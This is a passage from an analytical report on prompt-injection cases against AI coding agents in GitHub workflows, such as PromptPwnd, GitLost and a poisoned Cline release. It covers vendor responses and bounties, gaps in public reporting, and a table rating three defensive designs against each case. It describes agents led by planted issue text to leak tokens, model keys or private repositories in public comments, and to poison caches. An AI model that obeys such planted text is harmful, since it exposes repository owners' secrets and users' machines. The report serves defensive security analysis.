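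Anthropic's immediate fix blocked only the command Guan had used to read the credentials, and the company added security advice to its documentation. Guan points out that other commands give the same result. He recommends listing the tools an agent may use instead of those it may not, for the same reason that Saltzer and Schroeder preferred to list permissions. He is right about this flaw, but PromptPwnd worked against an agent that already had a short list of permitted commands. A more reliable fix is to move the credentials to a separate process that the agent can't read, as GitHub does in its Agentic Workflows.

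GitHub at first closed Guan's report on Copilot, calling the problem a known issue without significant risk and saying it couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan then showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had built the filter to prevent exactly this exposure. GitHub reopened the report and paid him, but still described the problem as an architectural limitation it had already identified. Both descriptions may be accurate. Operators who relied on the filter still needed to know that it covered only part of the machine, whether or not GitHub counted this as a new vulnerability.

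According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Automated tools warn maintainers about versions with a published advisory. Without one, maintainers who have pinned a vulnerable version of a component may keep running it indefinitely.

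People also disagree over whether GitLost is a flaw in GitHub's product. SiliconANGLE calls it a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) emphasizes a badly configured workflow. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports Noma's claim that no code change can fix the problem and adds that GitHub had not documented it.

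No code change can guarantee that a model will ignore planted text, so Noma's claim is right about the injection, but it is too pessimistic about the leak. An organization can withdraw the workflow's access to private repositories, and GitHub could make its compiler reject workflows that have such access while also reading strangers' issues and posting public comments. Noma itself recommends minimal permissions for the agent and limits on what it can post publicly. The overall severity depends on how many organizations have granted this access, and no one has published a count.

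A severity score doesn't settle that kind of question either, because it rates a flaw in an assumed setting. The same flaw can be trivial in one pipeline and disastrous in another, as with the empty-list bug in Anthropic's sandbox runtime.

### What case reports leave out

The library's maintainers can't work out from these cases how likely an attack is. They would need to know how many runs processed hostile text as well as how many went wrong. Ten thefts would be a rate of 10% if attackers had made 100 attempts, but 0.1% if they had made 10,000. GitInject's success rates are based on a known number of attempts, but the researchers made all of those attempts themselves.

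To judge a gate, someone would have to count two kinds of events that do not appear in public reports. The first is when the gate refuses to start an agent because the sandbox is missing, and a maintainer repairs the sandbox without anyone writing about it. The second is when the gate fails open on an honest pull request, and the maintainers may never learn that the agent ran unprotected.

The published cases also over-represent attacks with visible results. A stolen key in a public comment is easy to document and hard to dispute, but a reviewer that fails to report a vulnerability leaves no such trace, nor does a poisoned cache entry that nobody has loaded yet. The Cline release attracted attention partly because it installed a well-known program on users' machines. An attacker who wanted to keep the token could have waited, or published a change much harder to spot. The scarcity of reports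 about contaminated workspaces is therefore weak evidence that contamination is rare.

Researchers also tend to target popular products whose code or configuration is public, and companies that pay bounties. Private pipelines may be better or worse, but outsiders rarely get to examine them, so the public record depends on what companies decide to publish. When Willison recommended Anthropic's account in May 2026, he complained that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the products.

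Maintainers could easily supply some of the missing figures. The library's orchestrator already records each launch and the reason for each refusal. If it also recorded every safeguard later found to have been broken during a run, the maintainers could calculate how often the gate caught or missed a fault. Figures from a few hundred projects would be more informative about launch gates than another dozen demonstrations.

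### The cases against the three design choices

The table below lists inferences about what each design choice would have done alone, since nobody built these pipelines. The pre-step column assumes that the orchestrator hands over a prepared folder and starts the agent with no GitHub token and no network access except to the model. The gate column assumes that the gate tests the safeguards the operator was relying on, and the teardown column assumes that teardown covers caches and revokes temporary tokens.

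The gate would have made no difference in several cases, because the operators had deliberately granted the access that the attack used. Researchers looking for exploitable workflows will mostly find dangerous designs like these, and rarely a safeguard that failed to start on a particular day. The table therefore probably understates the gate's usefulness.

| Case | Trusted pre-step | Launch gate | Teardown |
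|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPwnd, and Comment and Control against Claude and Gemini | Would have limited it: no GitHub token to steal, but the model key could still leave in a comment | Would not have helped: no expected safeguard was missing | Would have limited it: GitHub's token stops working, but the model key stays valid |
| Cline release, by the route Khan described | Would have stopped it: without network access, the agent could not fetch the attacker's code or write to the cache | Would not have helped: the workflow ran as its maintainers had configured it | Would have stopped it: the poisoned entries would be gone before the nightly release |
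| Comment and Control against Copilot | Would have limited it: a separate job would push the code, so the agent would not need GitHub tokens | Would have stopped it, if the gate had placed a decoy credential in the neighbouring processes | Would have limited it: revoked tokens are useless afterward |
| GitLost | Would have stopped it: the agent would receive the issue and have no access to other repositories | Would not have helped: the operator had granted the access on purpose | Would not have helped: the comment was already public |
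| Claude Code's flaws before the trust question | Would have stopped them: the folder would not contain the stranger's settings | Would have limited them, where the operator relied on a sandbox: the command would run inside a working one | Would have limited them: it removes what the command left behind, but not what it sent out |
| Cowork leak through an approved domain | Would have limited it: the agent could leak only files prepared for the task | Would not have helped: the sandbox worked as designed and would pass | Would not have helped: the upload finished during the run |
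| Evaluations without the assumed isolation | Would not have helped: preparing the material does not restore isolation | Would have stopped them, if the gate had tested the isolation instead of reading the settings | Would not have helped: it acts only after the run |
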